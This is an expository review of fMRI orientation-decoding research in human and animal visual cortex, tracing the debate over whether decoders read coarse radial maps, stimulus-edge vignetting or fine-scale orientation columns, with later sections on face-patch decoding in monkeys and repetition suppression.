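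Each voxel's preferred orientation correlated with its preferred angle at 0.52, and at 0.78 among the half of voxels with the clearest signals. The orientation responses were only a fifth as large as the responses to the wedges, which may explain why earlier researchers could decode orientation without seeing a map. Freeman and colleagues suggested that V1 partly inherits the radial bias from the eye, where the receiving branches of some retinal cells stretch towards the centre of gaze. Researchers had also found radial biases in the relay between the eye and V1 in cats and monkeys.

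Freeman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ring whose edges faded over 5 degrees. The correlation dropped to 0.36 but remained highly significant. Roth and colleagues, however, later listed the stimulus aperture as a possible confound in measurements from this period. With fine, hard-edged stripes like Kamitani and Tong's, the correlation was 0.28. Freeman and colleagues did not find a clear radial map near the centre of gaze with any of their stimuli, but they noted that fMRI signals from that part of V1 are usually weaker.

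To test whether the map was enough to decode orientation, Freeman and colleagues sorted the voxels by preferred angle, averaged the responses within each group, and gave the decoder only these averages. Accuracy stayed well above chance even with very few groups, since voxels with similar preferred angles tended to share an orientation bias. When they grouped the same voxels at random, the biases cancelled and accuracy fell to chance.

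They then tested whether the map was necessary. As the grating turned, each voxel's response rose and fell in a wave, and the timing of the peak revealed the orientation it preferred. Freeman and colleagues removed the part of this wave that the voxel's preferred angle predicted. If y is the voxel's response over time and x is the predicted wave, the remainder is

r = y − [(y · x) / (x · x)] x

Accuracy in choosing among the 16 orientations fell from 54 to 20 per cent. Removing waves with randomly assigned peaks reduced it only to 43 per cent.

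Guessing would give 6.25 per cent, so some information survived the removal of the map. Freeman and colleagues attributed this remaining information to small errors in measuring and aligning the two maps, which they had scanned on different days. One cycle of the wave covers 180 degrees of orientation, so even a 10-degree error in a voxel's preferred angle shifts the predicted wave by 20 degrees of its cycle. The subtraction then leaves sin 20°, or about 34 per cent, of the original amplitude.

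To estimate the effect of such errors, they used one scan of the rotating wedges to remove the map from a second scan of the same wedges, after adding noise to match the accuracy of orientation decoding. The accuracy that remained was similar. Columns could still have contributed a little to the 20 per cent, because this comparison does not separate a small columnar signal from an alignment error. But if the biases had come only from chance samples of columns, they would have been unrelated to the map, and removing the map should have reduced accuracy about as much as removing random waves. Accuracy fell much more than that, which is good evidence that the map supplied most of the information, at least for large gratings away from the centre of gaze.

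### Spirals

Spirals can cancel the radial bias. A logarithmic spiral crosses every straight line drawn from the centre of gaze at the same angle. If a clockwise spiral crosses these lines at 45 degrees, its anticlockwise counterpart crosses them at 45 degrees in the opposite direction. A voxel that simply prefers radial stripes should therefore respond equally to both.

In 2009, Mannion and colleagues decoded the direction of spirals made from Glass patterns, which are fields of paired dots that people see as swirls. Clifford, Mannion and colleagues used this kind of evidence to challenge Freeman and colleagues in *Are coarse-scale orientation maps really necessary for orientation decoding?* (2011). If a decoder could distinguish spirals that a radial map could not, some other orientation signal had to exist, and columns were an obvious candidate.

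Alink and colleagues extended the test in 18 people, again with 2 mm voxels. They used gratings tilted 45 degrees to either side of vertical, and spirals at 45 degrees to the radial direction. They then divided each image into 36 patches and swapped alternate patches between the two members of a pair. The two resulting images still had opposite orientations at every point but looked much more alike overall.

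| Pair of images | Decoding accuracy in V1 |
|---|---|
| Gratings | 77% |
| Spirals | 69% |
| Patch-swapped gratings | 64% |
| Patch-swapped spirals | 62% |

All four decoding accuracies were above chance. The radial bias could not explain the decoding of spirals, although the higher accuracy for gratings suggested that it contributed to decoding them. The results for the patch-swapped images showed that decoding was possible without a difference in overall shape.

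Alink and colleagues then subtracted the average response within each of the 36 corresponding patches of V1. Decoding hardly changed, which they took as evidence that finer patterns were sufficient for decoding. Using only the average response for each quarter of the visual field, they could still decode the ordinary gratings and spirals, but not the patch-swapped versions. Both fine and coarse patterns therefore carried information. But subtracting a patch's average doesn't remove a slope within the patch, so part of what they called a fine pattern could still have belonged to a broad map.

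In 2013, Freeman's group at New York University proposed a simpler explanation for the spirals. A spiral cancels a coarse map only if every voxel's preference is exactly radial. In the three people they scanned, voxels representing areas more than 5 degrees from the centre of gaze mostly preferred radial orientations, but those representing closer areas tended to prefer nearly vertical ones.

At a spot diagonally up and to the right of the centre of gaze, the radial line is 45 degrees from horizontal. Two opposite spirals cross that line at 45 degrees, so one is vertical at that spot and the other is horizontal. A voxel that represents the spot and prefers vertical will respond more to the first spiral. Diagonally up and to the left, the spirals exchange orientations, so a voxel that prefers vertical will respond more to the second. A coarse vertical bias near the centre of gaze can therefore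 produce a preference for opposite spirals in neighbouring quarters of the visual field.

The New York group saw a pattern of this kind, although its exact layout differed between people. They used each voxel's responses to gratings and its position in the visual map to predict which spiral it would prefer. The correlations between predicted and measured preferences were 0.38, 0.46 and 0.39 in the three people. Measurement noise limited the correlation to at most about 0.65, so the predictions captured a substantial part of the pattern, but other influences could also have contributed.

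Decoding gave similar results. Accuracy for spirals was 96 per cent with all the V1 voxels in a hemisphere and 81 per cent when the decoder received only the average for each quarter of the visual field. Averaging random groups of voxels instead reduced accuracy to 61 per cent, and it was not significantly above chance in five of the six hemispheres.

Alink and colleagues had also found a vertical bias in the responses to spirals. The spiral experiments refuted a purely radial explanation, but a map with a radial bias in the periphery and a vertical bias near the centre could still explain the results. Even if such a map is sufficient, columns could contribute an additional signal. The extra 15 percentage points from using individual voxels could come from columns, from finer parts of the map, or just from having more independent measurements.

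Alink and colleagues doubted that the coarse pattern came only from the preferences of V1 neurons. The radial and vertical effects were about ten times smaller for the patch-swapped images, even though the orientations at each point differed just as much. This could be because attention spreads along continuous lines, or because higher visual areas send signals back to V1 about the overall shape. Small eye movements could also have mixed responses from adjacent patches, which would weaken the effects only in the swapped images. The New York group thought that the successful prediction from gratings to spirals was evidence against a strong influence of overall shape. But both contain long continuous lines, so the prediction does not fully address the patch-swapping result.

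### Moving the voxel grid

Freeman and colleagues argued in 2011 that chance samples of columns were unlikely to explain decoding across days, because voxels would never fall in exactly the same places twice. In 2013, the New York group moved the voxels deliberately. On every other run, they shifted the scanner's slices by 1 mm, half the width of a voxel and about half the width of a full set of orientation columns. They trained a decoder on one run, then tested it on the next run, with the slices shifted, and on the one after that, with the slices back in place.

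Two people each completed separate sessions for gratings and spirals. The shift did not measurably change accuracy for either pattern. Spiral decoding was almost perfect, so a small loss would have been hard to see, but grating accuracy could have fallen noticeably. The New York group concluded that the overwhelming majority of the signal was coarse.

How strong this evidence is depends on the blood flow. Without any blur, a 2 mm voxel shifted by 1 mm would keep half of its original cortex and gain an equal amount of new cortex. If its bias came from a random mixture of columns, the old and new biases would have a correlation of about 0.5. A decoder trained in the old position would then lose about half its d′. But Chaimow's estimate of the blur at 3 tesla, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 mm, gives a very different prediction. For blur alone, the correlation after a shift of distance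 s is

exp(−s² / 4σ²)

which is about 0.89 for a 1 mm shift. Including the width of the voxel raises it to about 0.91. The loss of d′ would be only about a tenth, and an experiment with two people could easily miss it.

The test is therefore strong evidence against a signal that depends on exactly which columns lie inside each voxel, but much weaker evidence against one that comes from chance surpluses of columns across several millimetres of cortex. The same calculation helps explain how a signal from such surpluses could persist despite imperfect alignment between scanning sessions.

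Head movement is a less controlled version of this experiment. Alink and colleagues found that people who moved more had lower decoding accuracy, with a correlation of −0.7. Accuracy ranged from 76 to 88 per cent in the five people who moved least and from 56 to 61 per cent in the five who moved most. This relationship appeared at almost every scale, but it should have been strongest at small scales if movement had mainly disrupted fine patterns. Restless participants may have had lower accuracy simply because they paid less attention or looked away more often.

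### The dispute in 2013

*Decoding and the spatial scale of cortical organization* (Freeman, Merriam and Konkle, 2013) brought the competing views together for a symposium that May. Merriam, from the New York group, argued that the coarse map was probably "the major, if not the only, source of information" for orientation decoding. Kim and Shmuel presented evidence from cats that local irregularities could contribute.

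Kim and Shmuel reanalysed scans of cats with voxels 0.156 mm wide and 1 mm deep, in which an iron-based contrast agent removed the contribution of large vessels. They combined the voxels into larger ones, up to 3 mm wide. The cats' orientation preferences repeated every 1.0 to 1.4 mm, so the largest voxels covered more than two cycles. A decoder could still identify the orientation better than chance. It also worked with patterns that repeated about every 2.5 mm, the scale of local irregularities, and slightly less accurately with patterns that repeated about every 10 mm.

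These results showed that large veins are not essential and that column irregularities can produce a usable signal in a large voxel. The size of that signal in a human scan at 3 tesla remained unknown, because the contrast agent changed which vessels contributed to the measurements, and combining sharp measurements afterwards removes less fine detail than the blur of an ordinary BOLD scan.

By this point, Alink and colleagues and the New York group accepted that human V1 had coarse orientation biases, and that these were enough to decode gratings. Neither thought successful decoding proved access to columns. Alink and colleagues said their results left hyperacuity an open question, and the New York group acknowledged that ordinary voxels might combine fine and coarse signals.

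They disagreed about how much the finer patterns added and where those patterns came from. Part of the difficulty was the meaning of "fine". The New York group used the word for variation over about 1 mm and "coarse" for variation over about 1 cm. Alink and colleagues obtained their best results, more than 80 per cent for gratings, at a scale they described as about 5 mm, which was the width of a smoothing kernel. They isolated each scale by subtracting one smoothed pattern from another whose kernel was 1 mm wider or narrower. With kernels of about 5 mm, this method favours patterns that repeat roughly every 8 to 10 mm. Their most informative patterns were therefore several times larger than a full set of orientation columns, and close to what the New York group called coarse.

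The New York group suggested a more decisive experiment, in which researchers would measure human orientation columns with a high-resolution scanner, combine the measurements into voxels of ordinary size, and compare decoding before and after removing the columns' contribution. Alink and colleagues also wanted measurements that linked neural patterns smaller than a voxel to the fMRI signal, without larger patterns confounding the result.

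## 2014 to 2026: the edge of the stimulus and what remains without it

In 2014, Carlson used a simulation to show that a voxel might have an orientation preference even if its neurons, taken together, have none. Both sides in 2013 had assumed that the neurons collectively share the voxel's preference, and disagreed about whether that preference varied over a few columns or across the whole of V1. In Carlson's model of V1, every voxel drew equally on filters for every orientation. When the model received gratings inside a ring, like those in the scanning experiments, the summed responses still depended on the grating's orientation. They were larger wherever the edge of the ring crossed the stripes at a right angle.

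A ring around the centre of gaze has roughly horizontal edges at the top and bottom, and roughly vertical edges at the sides. Vertical stripes therefore meet the edge at a right angle at the top and bottom, and horizontal stripes do so at the sides. In both cases, the model responds most strongly where the stripes point towards the centre of gaze. This pattern is the radial bias, and the model produces it without any orientation bias built into its voxels.

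### How an edge changes a grating

*Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, a 2018 paper by Roth, Heeger and Merriam, followed up Carlson's result. In a review published with it, Kriegeskorte, who had worked with Alink on the spiral experiments, gave a simple example of the edge's effect. Broad black and white bars stop abruptly at an edge perpendicular to them, so each bar has an end as well as two sides. V1 neurons with small receptive fields respond to both the ends and the sides, so the display activates neurons with a wider range of preferred orientations. An edge parallel to the bars only adds another side with the same orientation as the rest.

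Soft edges have a similar effect, which a little algebra makes clear. A grating with vertical stripes varies only from left to right, as cos(2πfx), where f is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. Suppose that its contrast also changes gently from top to bottom, as cos(2πgy). The product is the sum of two new gratings:

cos(2πfx) · cos(2πgy) = ½ cos(2π(fx + gy)) + ½ cos(2π(fx − gy))

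If f is 1 and g is 0.3, the new gratings tilt about 17 degrees to either side of vertical. They have √(1² + 0.3²), or 1.04, cycles per degree, so the stripes are almost as wide as before. Now suppose that the contrast changes from left to right instead:

cos(2πfx) · cos(2πgx) = ½ cos(2π(f + g)x) + ½ cos(2π(f − g)x)

Both new gratings are still vertical, but they have 1.3 and 0.7 cycles per degree.

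A voxel that adds up all orientations equally loses nothing when stripes tilt by 17 degrees. But V1 neurons also respond best to stripes of a particular width. In the model that Roth, Heeger and Merriam used, each group of filters covered a range of half an octave, which around 1 cycle per degree means roughly 0.84 to 1.19. The tilted gratings fall inside this range, whereas the gratings at 1.3 and 0.7 fall outside it. The voxel therefore responds more when contrast changes along the stripes than when it changes across them. (They summed the responses over orientations only, within the group of filters that responded most strongly. A voxel that also weighted every stripe width equally would recover much of the lost energy.)

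They called the effect vignetting, because any change of contrast can cause it, even one without a visible edge. Blurring the border of a grating only spreads the effect over a larger area. This weakens one of Freeman and colleagues' checks from 2011, in which they repeated their experiment with a ring whose edges faded over 5 degrees and still found a radial map.

In 2015, Clifford and Mannion suggested that Carlson's result was an artefact of the simulation. Roth, Heeger and Merriam therefore designed their filters to cover all positions, orientations and stripe widths evenly. Their model also produced a radial map when given the same kind of gratings that Freeman and colleagues had used.

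### Voxels with more than one peak

While some researchers were developing this explanation of the coarse map, others looked for orientation information that no coarse map could supply. Freeman and colleagues had found that some information remained after they removed the radial map, but no more than they expected from errors in measuring the map. Pratte, Sy and colleagues argued in *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding* (2016) that this comparison was unfair.

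They first repeated the experiment with 3 mm voxels and obtained the same result. After they removed the radial map, a decoder chose correctly among 16 orientations 26 per cent of the time, no better than the baseline. That baseline came from removing the position map from responses to the rotating wedges. But a voxel's response to a turning grating rises and falls as a smooth cosine wave, whereas its response to a hard-edged wedge has a sharper peak. A sharp peak contains faster waves on top of the basic one, which was all that Freeman and colleagues had subtracted. The decoder could still read the wedge's position from the faster waves, so the baseline was too high.

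Pratte and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the faster waves too and, in a separate experiment, by using a wedge whose sides faded gradually, which produced weaker fast waves. Both changes lowered the baseline enough for orientation decoding to exceed it.

A third experiment kept the original wedge and analysis but slowed the rotation from 24 to 72 seconds per cycle. Blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, so it smooths out rapid changes. When the grating turns quickly, a voxel's separate peaks for two or three orientations blur into one, while a single broad peak, such as the radial bias, remains almost intact. At the slower speed, decoding again exceeded the baseline.

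The fourth experiment held each grating at one orientation for 16 seconds instead of rotating it. Pratte and colleagues fitted each voxel's responses with curves of increasing complexity. A curve with a single peak best described about a third of V1 voxels, and nearly all the rest needed a more complex one. A curve that allowed two peaks predicted new data better than a single cosine in 95 per cent of voxels, and allowing a third peak improved the predictions in 51 per cent. The extra peaks helped most in the voxels with the cleanest data, which suggests that they were not just noise.

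A combination of radial and vertical biases doesn't easily explain such curves. If each bias follows a cosine that peaks once every 180 degrees, their sum does as well:

a cos(2θ − α) + b cos(2θ − β) = c cos(2θ − γ)

An uneven sample of columns could produce several peaks, because individual neurons respond to a narrower range of orientations than such a cosine covers. But some coarse preferences also have two peaks. Pratte and colleagues cite earlier evidence that V1 as a whole responds more strongly to horizontal and vertical gratings than to oblique ones. This preference would add two peaks to every voxel, but it would not explain a third. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the radial bias as the only source, but weaker evidence for columns.

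### Opposite preferences in the same patch

Alink and colleagues tried a different test in 2017. They began with the fact that voxels differ in sensitivity, which was a problem for all the earlier filtering experiments, including their own. For example, a voxel that contains only grey matter will respond more strongly than one that is half white matter. They called the pattern of sensitivities across voxels the "voxel gain field".

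Suppose a coarse map gives every part of a small patch of V1 the same 1-unit preference for radial stripes. Three neighbouring voxels with sensitivities of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7 will show preferences of 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7 units. Subtracting their average leaves −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. A decoder could use this fine pattern, even though the neurons' preferences were the same throughout the patch.

However, a voxel's sensitivity should not be negative, so it can weaken or strengthen a preference but not reverse it. In the example, all three voxels still prefer radial stripes before the subtraction. If some voxels in a small patch reliably preferred the opposite orientation, a smooth map combined with uneven sensitivity could not be the whole explanation.

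Alink and colleagues looked for such voxels in the scans of gratings and spirals they had published in 2013. They examined four patches of V1, each representing the middle of one quarter of the visual field. In each patch, one of the two diagonal gratings was radial and the other was tangential (at right angles to radial), while one spiral was vertical and the other was horizontal. They sorted the voxels by preference using only the training data, then trained a decoder on each set. If the unusual preferences had come from noise, they would not have recurred in the test data.

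| Voxels available to the decoder | Gratings | Spirals |
|---|---|---|
| All voxels in the patches | 74% | 68% |
| Only voxels with the common preference (radial or vertical) | 75% | 68% |
| Only voxels with the opposite preference (tangential or horizontal) | 63% | 56% |

All six accuracies were above chance. Many voxels also seemed to have the opposite preferences, about 44 per cent for tangential stripes and 42 per cent for horizontal ones, though noise must account for some of these. On a scale from 0 (the preferences did not repeat at all in new data) to 1 (they repeated perfectly), radial preferences scored 0.33, tangential 0.18, vertical 0.21 and horizontal 0.09.

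Alink and colleagues thought the signal might come from veins about as large as a voxel, whose branches happen to drain more blood from columns with one preference than from others. They did not conclude that a voxel can measure individual columns.

Vignetting is another possible explanation. The images in this experiment had more edges than an ordinary ring, because thin grey lines divided them into 36 tiles. Some lines circled the centre of gaze, and others ran outwards from it. Radial stripes meet the circles at right angles, and tangential stripes meet the outward lines at right angles. Roth, Heeger and Merriam therefore argued that the display should produce a mixture of radial and tangential preferences, which is what Alink and colleagues had found. Kriegeskorte, a co-author of the 2017 experiment, accepted that this reasoning made sense and that the extra edges complicated the results.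 He suggested a simulation to estimate the strength of the effect.

The spirals are harder to explain this way. Both spirals cross every circle and every outward line at 45 degrees, so a straight stretch of either kind of edge should affect both spirals equally. The corners of the tiles might be an exception, because contrast changes diagonally there. The evidence from the spirals is also the weakest. The decoder that used only horizontal-preferring voxels was right 56 per cent of the time (p < 0.04), compared with p < 0.0005 for tangential-preferring voxels and gratings.

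### Rings and wedges

Roth, Heeger and Merriam tested vignetting in 13 people using a grating that filled most of the display and turned through 16 orientations every 24 seconds. They multiplied the grating by a second pattern, called a modulator, which changed the grating's contrast but not its orientation and stayed still throughout each scan. One modulator consisted of concentric rings and the other of wedges. A still pattern alone cannot make the brain's response rise and fall in time with the grating, so any such rhythm had to come from the grating or from its interaction with the modulator.

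Directly above the centre of gaze, the contrast of the rings changes from top to bottom, so vignetting should make a voxel that represents that spot respond most to vertical stripes. The contrast of the wedges changes from left to right there, so the same voxel should respond most to horizontal stripes. The same reasoning applies across the display, so each voxel's preference should turn by 90 degrees when wedges replace rings. A preference that came from columns, or from a true radial bias among the neurons, should stay the same.

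The measured preferences turned by 90 degrees both in the five people scanned at 3 tesla, with voxels about 2 mm wide, and in the eight scanned at 7 tesla, with voxels of 1.2 or 0.9 mm. Hard-edged and smoothly varying modulators had similar effects, as the theory predicted.

Decoding showed the same reversal. A decoder trained and tested with one modulator was highly accurate, but when Roth, Heeger and Merriam trained it with one modulator and tested it with the other, its accuracy fell below chance. Unrelated patterns would have produced chance accuracy, so below-chance accuracy means that the decoder made systematic errors. When the researchers shifted the orientation labels for one modulator by 90 degrees, accuracy rose almost to its original level. The small remaining gap was statistically significant (p = 0.046). It could have come from the circular inner and outer borders, which were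 the same in both displays, but the researchers could not rule out another source of orientation information.

With only one modulator, the decoder would have looked like an excellent detector of orientation. The experimenters discovered its failure only by varying the modulator, which normally stayed fixed. Researchers later tested language-model probes in the same way, by changing the format of a text.

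These results also change how to interpret the map that Freeman and colleagues measured in 2011. Kriegeskorte pointed out that their ring-shaped stimulus was so narrow that every part of it was near an edge. Much of the radial map may therefore have reflected changes in contrast rather than the preferences of V1 neurons. The 2011 evidence that decoding relied on a coarse pattern still holds, but the study's explanation for that pattern, the shape of cells in the retina, is no longer necessary.

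Edges could also create a radial bias through neurons that do prefer particular orientations. Stripes outside a V1 neuron's receptive field tend to suppress its response, and for many neurons the suppression is strongest from stripes beyond the two ends of the field, along the preferred orientation. An edge perpendicular to the stripes removes the stripes beyond one end, so the neuron responds more. Roth, Heeger and Merriam left this mechanism out of their model so that only vignetting could cause the model's biases, but they acknowledged that the mechanism might contribute in the brain.

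The problem extends beyond human brain scans. *Stimulus vignetting* raised the possibility that earlier reports of orientation tuning in the relay between the eye and V1, in human fMRI and mouse recordings, had the same cause. More recently, *Orientation Maps in Mouse Superior Colliculus Explained by Population Model* described a simulation of neurons with circular receptive fields, which have no orientation preference of their own. These simulated neurons responded differently to horizontal and vertical bars near the edge of a simulated screen.

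### How far the edge effect reaches

The two modulators in the 2018 experiment spread changes of contrast over the whole display, which made vignetting as likely as possible to outweigh other signals. Kamitani and Tong's 2005 gratings filled a plain ring from 1.5 to 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, and much of that ring was far from either edge. Vignetting could therefore dominate the 2018 results and still explain only part of the 2005 results.

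Carlson's group had already looked for this difference. Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues (2017), in *Edge-related activity is not necessary to explain orientation decoding*, estimated which part of the visual field each voxel responded to, then measured how well they could decode the orientation of a large ring-shaped grating from voxels at different distances from its edges. If edges supplied the information, accuracy should have peaked at both the inner and the outer edge. It peaked only near the inner edge, and orientation was decodable across the whole ring. The voxels that contributed most to decoding were scattered almost at random, with slightly more of them near the centre of gaze. Wardle and colleagues concluded that activity from the edges was probably not necessary for decoding.

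In their published response to reviewers, Roth, Heeger and Merriam countered that a voxel centred in the middle of a ring may still respond weakly to its edge, because the region that a voxel responds to has no sharp boundary. A decoder can add up many of these weak responses. The objection also applies to Pratte and colleagues, who used similar reasoning to Wardle and colleagues when they dismissed edges because orientation information appeared throughout V1. It even applies to a grating that fills the screen, since the screen has an edge. But an edge effect that can reach voxels at any distance is very difficult to rule out with gratings, and the objection does not explain why accuracy did not peak at the outer edge.

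Roth, Heeger and Merriam thought vignetting was probably the only source of orientation information at ordinary resolutions, but they said their experiment could not settle this. Their model's predictions correlated with the measured preferences of individual voxels at 0.26 and 0.20, which de Lange and Ekman considered modest enough to leave room for other sources. Errors in measuring each voxel's position and preference must have lowered these correlations, but without an estimate of the highest correlation the noise allowed, we cannot tell from them how much of the signal vignetting explains.

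Comparing voxel sizes tests the role of columns more directly. A smaller voxel covers fewer columns, so any signal from them should be stronger. Vignetting should hardly change, because neighbouring neurons represent neighbouring parts of the display and respond similarly to its edges. Roth, Heeger and Merriam found no sign of a columnar signal with either 2 mm or 0.9 mm voxels.

This is unsurprising at 3 tesla, because the blood-flow signal is blurred. The result at 7 tesla is more informative, because columns could have made a noticeable contribution there. By Chaimow's estimate of the blur at that field strength, a regular 2 mm pattern would keep about 40 per cent of its contrast, or about 28 per cent after averaging over the width of a 0.9 mm voxel. However, Roth, Heeger and Merriam acknowledged that strong vignetting, which their displays were designed to produce, might have hidden a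 weaker columnar signal.

### Natural scenes

Vignetting may have hidden the neurons' own preferences in experiments with gratings, but photographs offered another way to look for them. In 2022, Roth and colleagues, now including Kay, used a large public collection of 7-tesla scans with voxels 1.8 mm wide. Eight people had each viewed between 9,000 and 10,000 different colour photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. Orientations vary within and between photographs, and having so many let the team fit a detailed model to every voxel.

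Roth and colleagues compared two models on data that had not been used to fit them. Both models passed each picture through filters for different orientations and stripe widths, then used the filters' responses in the part of the picture that the voxel represented. The constrained model summed these responses across orientations before weighting them, so it could reproduce vignetting but not a true orientation preference. The full model had a separate weight for each combination of orientation and stripe width, which gave it 57 parameters, compared with 8 for the constrained model.

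On average, the full model was barely better than the constrained model, explaining 3.11 per cent of the variation in voxels' responses (R²) against 3.10 per cent. In the median voxel, the constrained model did slightly but significantly better, with 2.12 per cent against 2.04. These figures alone would give no reason to think that the voxels were tuned to orientation.

Two further findings support the case for tuning. The first is that the full model's advantage tended to be larger in voxels with better data. In a noisy voxel, a model with 57 adjustable numbers will fit a good deal of noise and then predict new responses badly, even if the voxel has a real preference. Roth and colleagues judged each voxel's quality from a separate experiment that mapped its position in the visual field. The correlation between quality and the full model's advantage was 0.24, so quality accounted for only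 about 6 per cent of the variation in that advantage, but the correlation was positive, as expected, and extremely unlikely to be due to chance. The best voxels mostly represented areas away from the centre of gaze.

Roth and colleagues also mapped each voxel's preferred orientation, which they found by calculating how its fitted model would respond to a range of gratings. The preferences changed smoothly around the visual field and were roughly radial, meaning that they pointed towards the centre of gaze. A radial map fitted them better than a map in which every voxel preferred vertical, or one in which each voxel preferred whichever of horizontal and vertical was closer to radial. The radial map fitted best between 2 and 4 degrees from the centre of gaze, and near the horizontal and vertical axes. Noise shared between neighbouring voxels might give them similar preferences, but there is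 no reason to expect it to make those preferences radial. The map is therefore stronger evidence than the small difference in explained variation.

Roth and colleagues also checked whether vignetting had affected the full model. They subtracted everything the constrained model could explain, fitted the full model to what remained, and obtained nearly the same map. When they instead fitted the full model to the constrained model's predictions, the preferences were random. The kind of vignetting their filters capture therefore did not produce the map. An effect missing from both models, such as uneven suppression from outside the receptive field, could still have contributed.

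Human V1 thus appears to have a coarse orientation map, though a weak one once the effect of vignetting is removed. The map's smoothness is evidence that voxels' orientation preferences don't come mainly from chance samples of columns. Roth and colleagues said that their findings "settle a long-standing debate". The findings make it very likely that the map exists, but individual voxels could still deviate slightly from it, and columns could cause some of those deviations.

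### Columns at 7 tesla

Nobody in the dispute doubted that humans have orientation columns. Yacoub, Harel and Uğurbil had imaged them at 7 tesla, at a resolution finer than a millimetre, in *High-field fMRI unveils orientation columns in humans* (2008). They found that a full set of orientations was roughly twice as wide as in monkeys. The scans also showed how individual columns were arranged, which Haynes and Rees had said their own signal could not do, and this was possible because of sharper measurements rather than a better decoder.

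In 2026, Haenelt and colleagues used ocular dominance columns to decode which eye had seen a picture, and found that even high resolution leaves some doubt about the source of a signal. Coarse patterns can affect this decoding too, because the inner and outer halves of each retina do not drive V1 equally. Veins also drain towards the surface of the cortex, so information decoded there may have come from neurons further down.

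Haenelt and colleagues decoded which eye had received the picture from signals at different depths of the cortex. They used two forms of BOLD imaging and a third method that measures changes in blood volume instead of oxygen. Decoding worked with all three methods, but the way accuracy varied with depth showed the influence of larger veins in every case. Decoding the eye from a thin layer of cortex therefore doesn't show that the neurons responsible are in that layer.

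## 2015 to 2019: what successful and failed decoding say about the code

Researchers in the orientation dispute could not check their decoders against the underlying neurons, because their human subjects had no electrodes in V1. In monkeys, researchers can use both fMRI and electrodes. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared the two methods in the face patches, small regions in the temporal lobe that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. The neurons carried information about both the identity and the angle of the face in a photograph, but the researchers could decode only the angle from the voxels.

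### Faces that the voxels did not distinguish

Dubois (2013), in *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, had already described an early version of the experiment. It used 20 photographs of four men, each shown from five angles between full left and full right profile. The single-neuron recordings came from earlier work with three monkeys. A linear decoder identified the man almost perfectly from the responses of 159 neurons in AM, the patch nearest the front of the brain. In AL, the next patch back, 105 neurons carried information about both identity and angle.

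Two other monkeys looked at the same photographs in a 3-tesla scanner. The scans used voxels 1 mm wide and an iron-based contrast agent that roughly triples the contrast relative to the noise, so conditions were better than in most human studies. The decoder could tell the angle from the voxels of every patch tested, in both monkeys. When it used voxels from AL, it confused left and right profiles, as expected, because neurons in AL respond similarly to those two views.

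Decoding from fMRI could not identify which of the four men was shown using face patch AM in either monkey. In one monkey, it seemed to identify one of the men from patches further back, but that man's photographs were clearly brighter than the others, and Dubois attributed the success to that.

The 2015 paper reached the same conclusion with more animals. According to Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the study used five faces and scanned five monkeys, only one of which also had electrodes.

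### Why clustering matters

Noise alone cannot explain the failure to decode identity, because AL's neurons carried information about both identity and angle, and a noisy scan should have hidden both. Angle also involved slightly fewer active neurons in AL than identity did, so the failure can't be explained by identity activating fewer neurons and changing the blood flow less.

Neurons in AL within 1 mm of each other tended to prefer the same angles, but their preferences for particular people were no more alike than expected by chance.

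A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a voxel averages N neurons, that each has a preference of typical size δ, and that the preferences of any two neurons have a correlation of ρ. The preference that remains in the average is typically

δ √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

A 1 mm voxel holds about 25,000 neurons at the density Dubois used. If their preferences are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the voxel keeps about 0.6 per cent of a single neuron's preference. If ρ is 0.1, it keeps about 32 per cent, 50 times as much. With independent noise, d′ grows with the square root of the number of voxels, so a decoder would need 2,500 times as many voxels when ρ is 0 to perform as well as when ρ is 0.1. In the two scanned monkeys, AL contained 235 and 312 voxels.

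Orientation in V1 is much easier to decode. Neurons with similar orientation preferences are clustered in columns, so a 3 mm voxel averages over about a dozen columns rather than a million unrelated cells.

Clustering may not be the whole explanation. Neurons in AM were only weakly clustered by preferred angle, as they were by preferred identity, yet the decoder could still read the angle there. The early version of the experiment also showed each monkey each photograph only five times, so it could have missed a faint identity signal.

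Researchers can sometimes decode facial identity from fMRI. Axelrod and Yovel (2015), in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, did so from a face-selective region in people, and noted that several earlier studies had too. Famous faces also differ in what people know and feel about them, which might help a decoder. Neuroskeptic pointed out that the failure to decode identity in monkeys shows that a region can contain information that a decoder does not find in its voxels.

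### Repetition suppression

Neurons usually respond less to a stimulus when it is repeated soon afterwards. This drop, called repetition suppression, can reveal preferences that cancel within a voxel. If half of a voxel's neurons prefer one face and half prefer another, both faces produce the same total response. But seeing the first face mainly reduces later responses in the neurons that prefer it, so showing it again should produce a weaker total response than switching to the second face.

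Rigotti and Fusi (2016), in *Estimating the dimensionality of neural responses with fMRI Repetition Suppression*, worked out what the size of the drop would measure. In their model, each neuron's response to the second stimulus shrinks in proportion to its own response to the first. If fᵢ(k) is neuron i's response to stimulus k, and α sets the strength of the fatigue, the voxel's response to stimulus l after stimulus k falls by approximately

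α Σ fᵢ(k) fᵢ(l)

This sum is large when the same neurons respond strongly to both stimuli. Suppose a voxel has two neurons, and face A drives them at 10 and 2 units while face B drives them at 2 and 10, so the total is 12 for either face. With α at 0.02, showing A twice reduces the second response by 0.02 × (100 + 4), or 2.08 units. Showing A and then B reduces it by 0.02 × (20 + 20), or 0.8 units. The voxel's second response is therefore 9.92 when the face repeats and 11.2 when it changes, even though the voxel responds equally to both faces without adaptation.

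With more stimuli, the drops for all possible pairs form a table. Rigotti and Fusi showed that the table's rank, a count of its independent rows, equals the number of independent patterns among the neurons' responses. They simulated an area that received input from two others, each with ten possible states. The method found 19 independent patterns when each neuron responded to only one input, and about 99 when the neurons mixed both inputs equally. A single voxel could in principle reveal this difference even if its average response never changed.

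The method assumes that the blood-flow signal sums the neurons' firing linearly, although experiments that Logothetis reviewed found that the signal follows an area's input and internal processing more closely than its output. It also assumes that the drop comes mainly from fatigue in the neurons themselves. Rigotti and Fusi said that further simulations, which they left out for lack of space, gave similar results when the fatigue affected the neurons' inputs. They had not tried the method on real scans.

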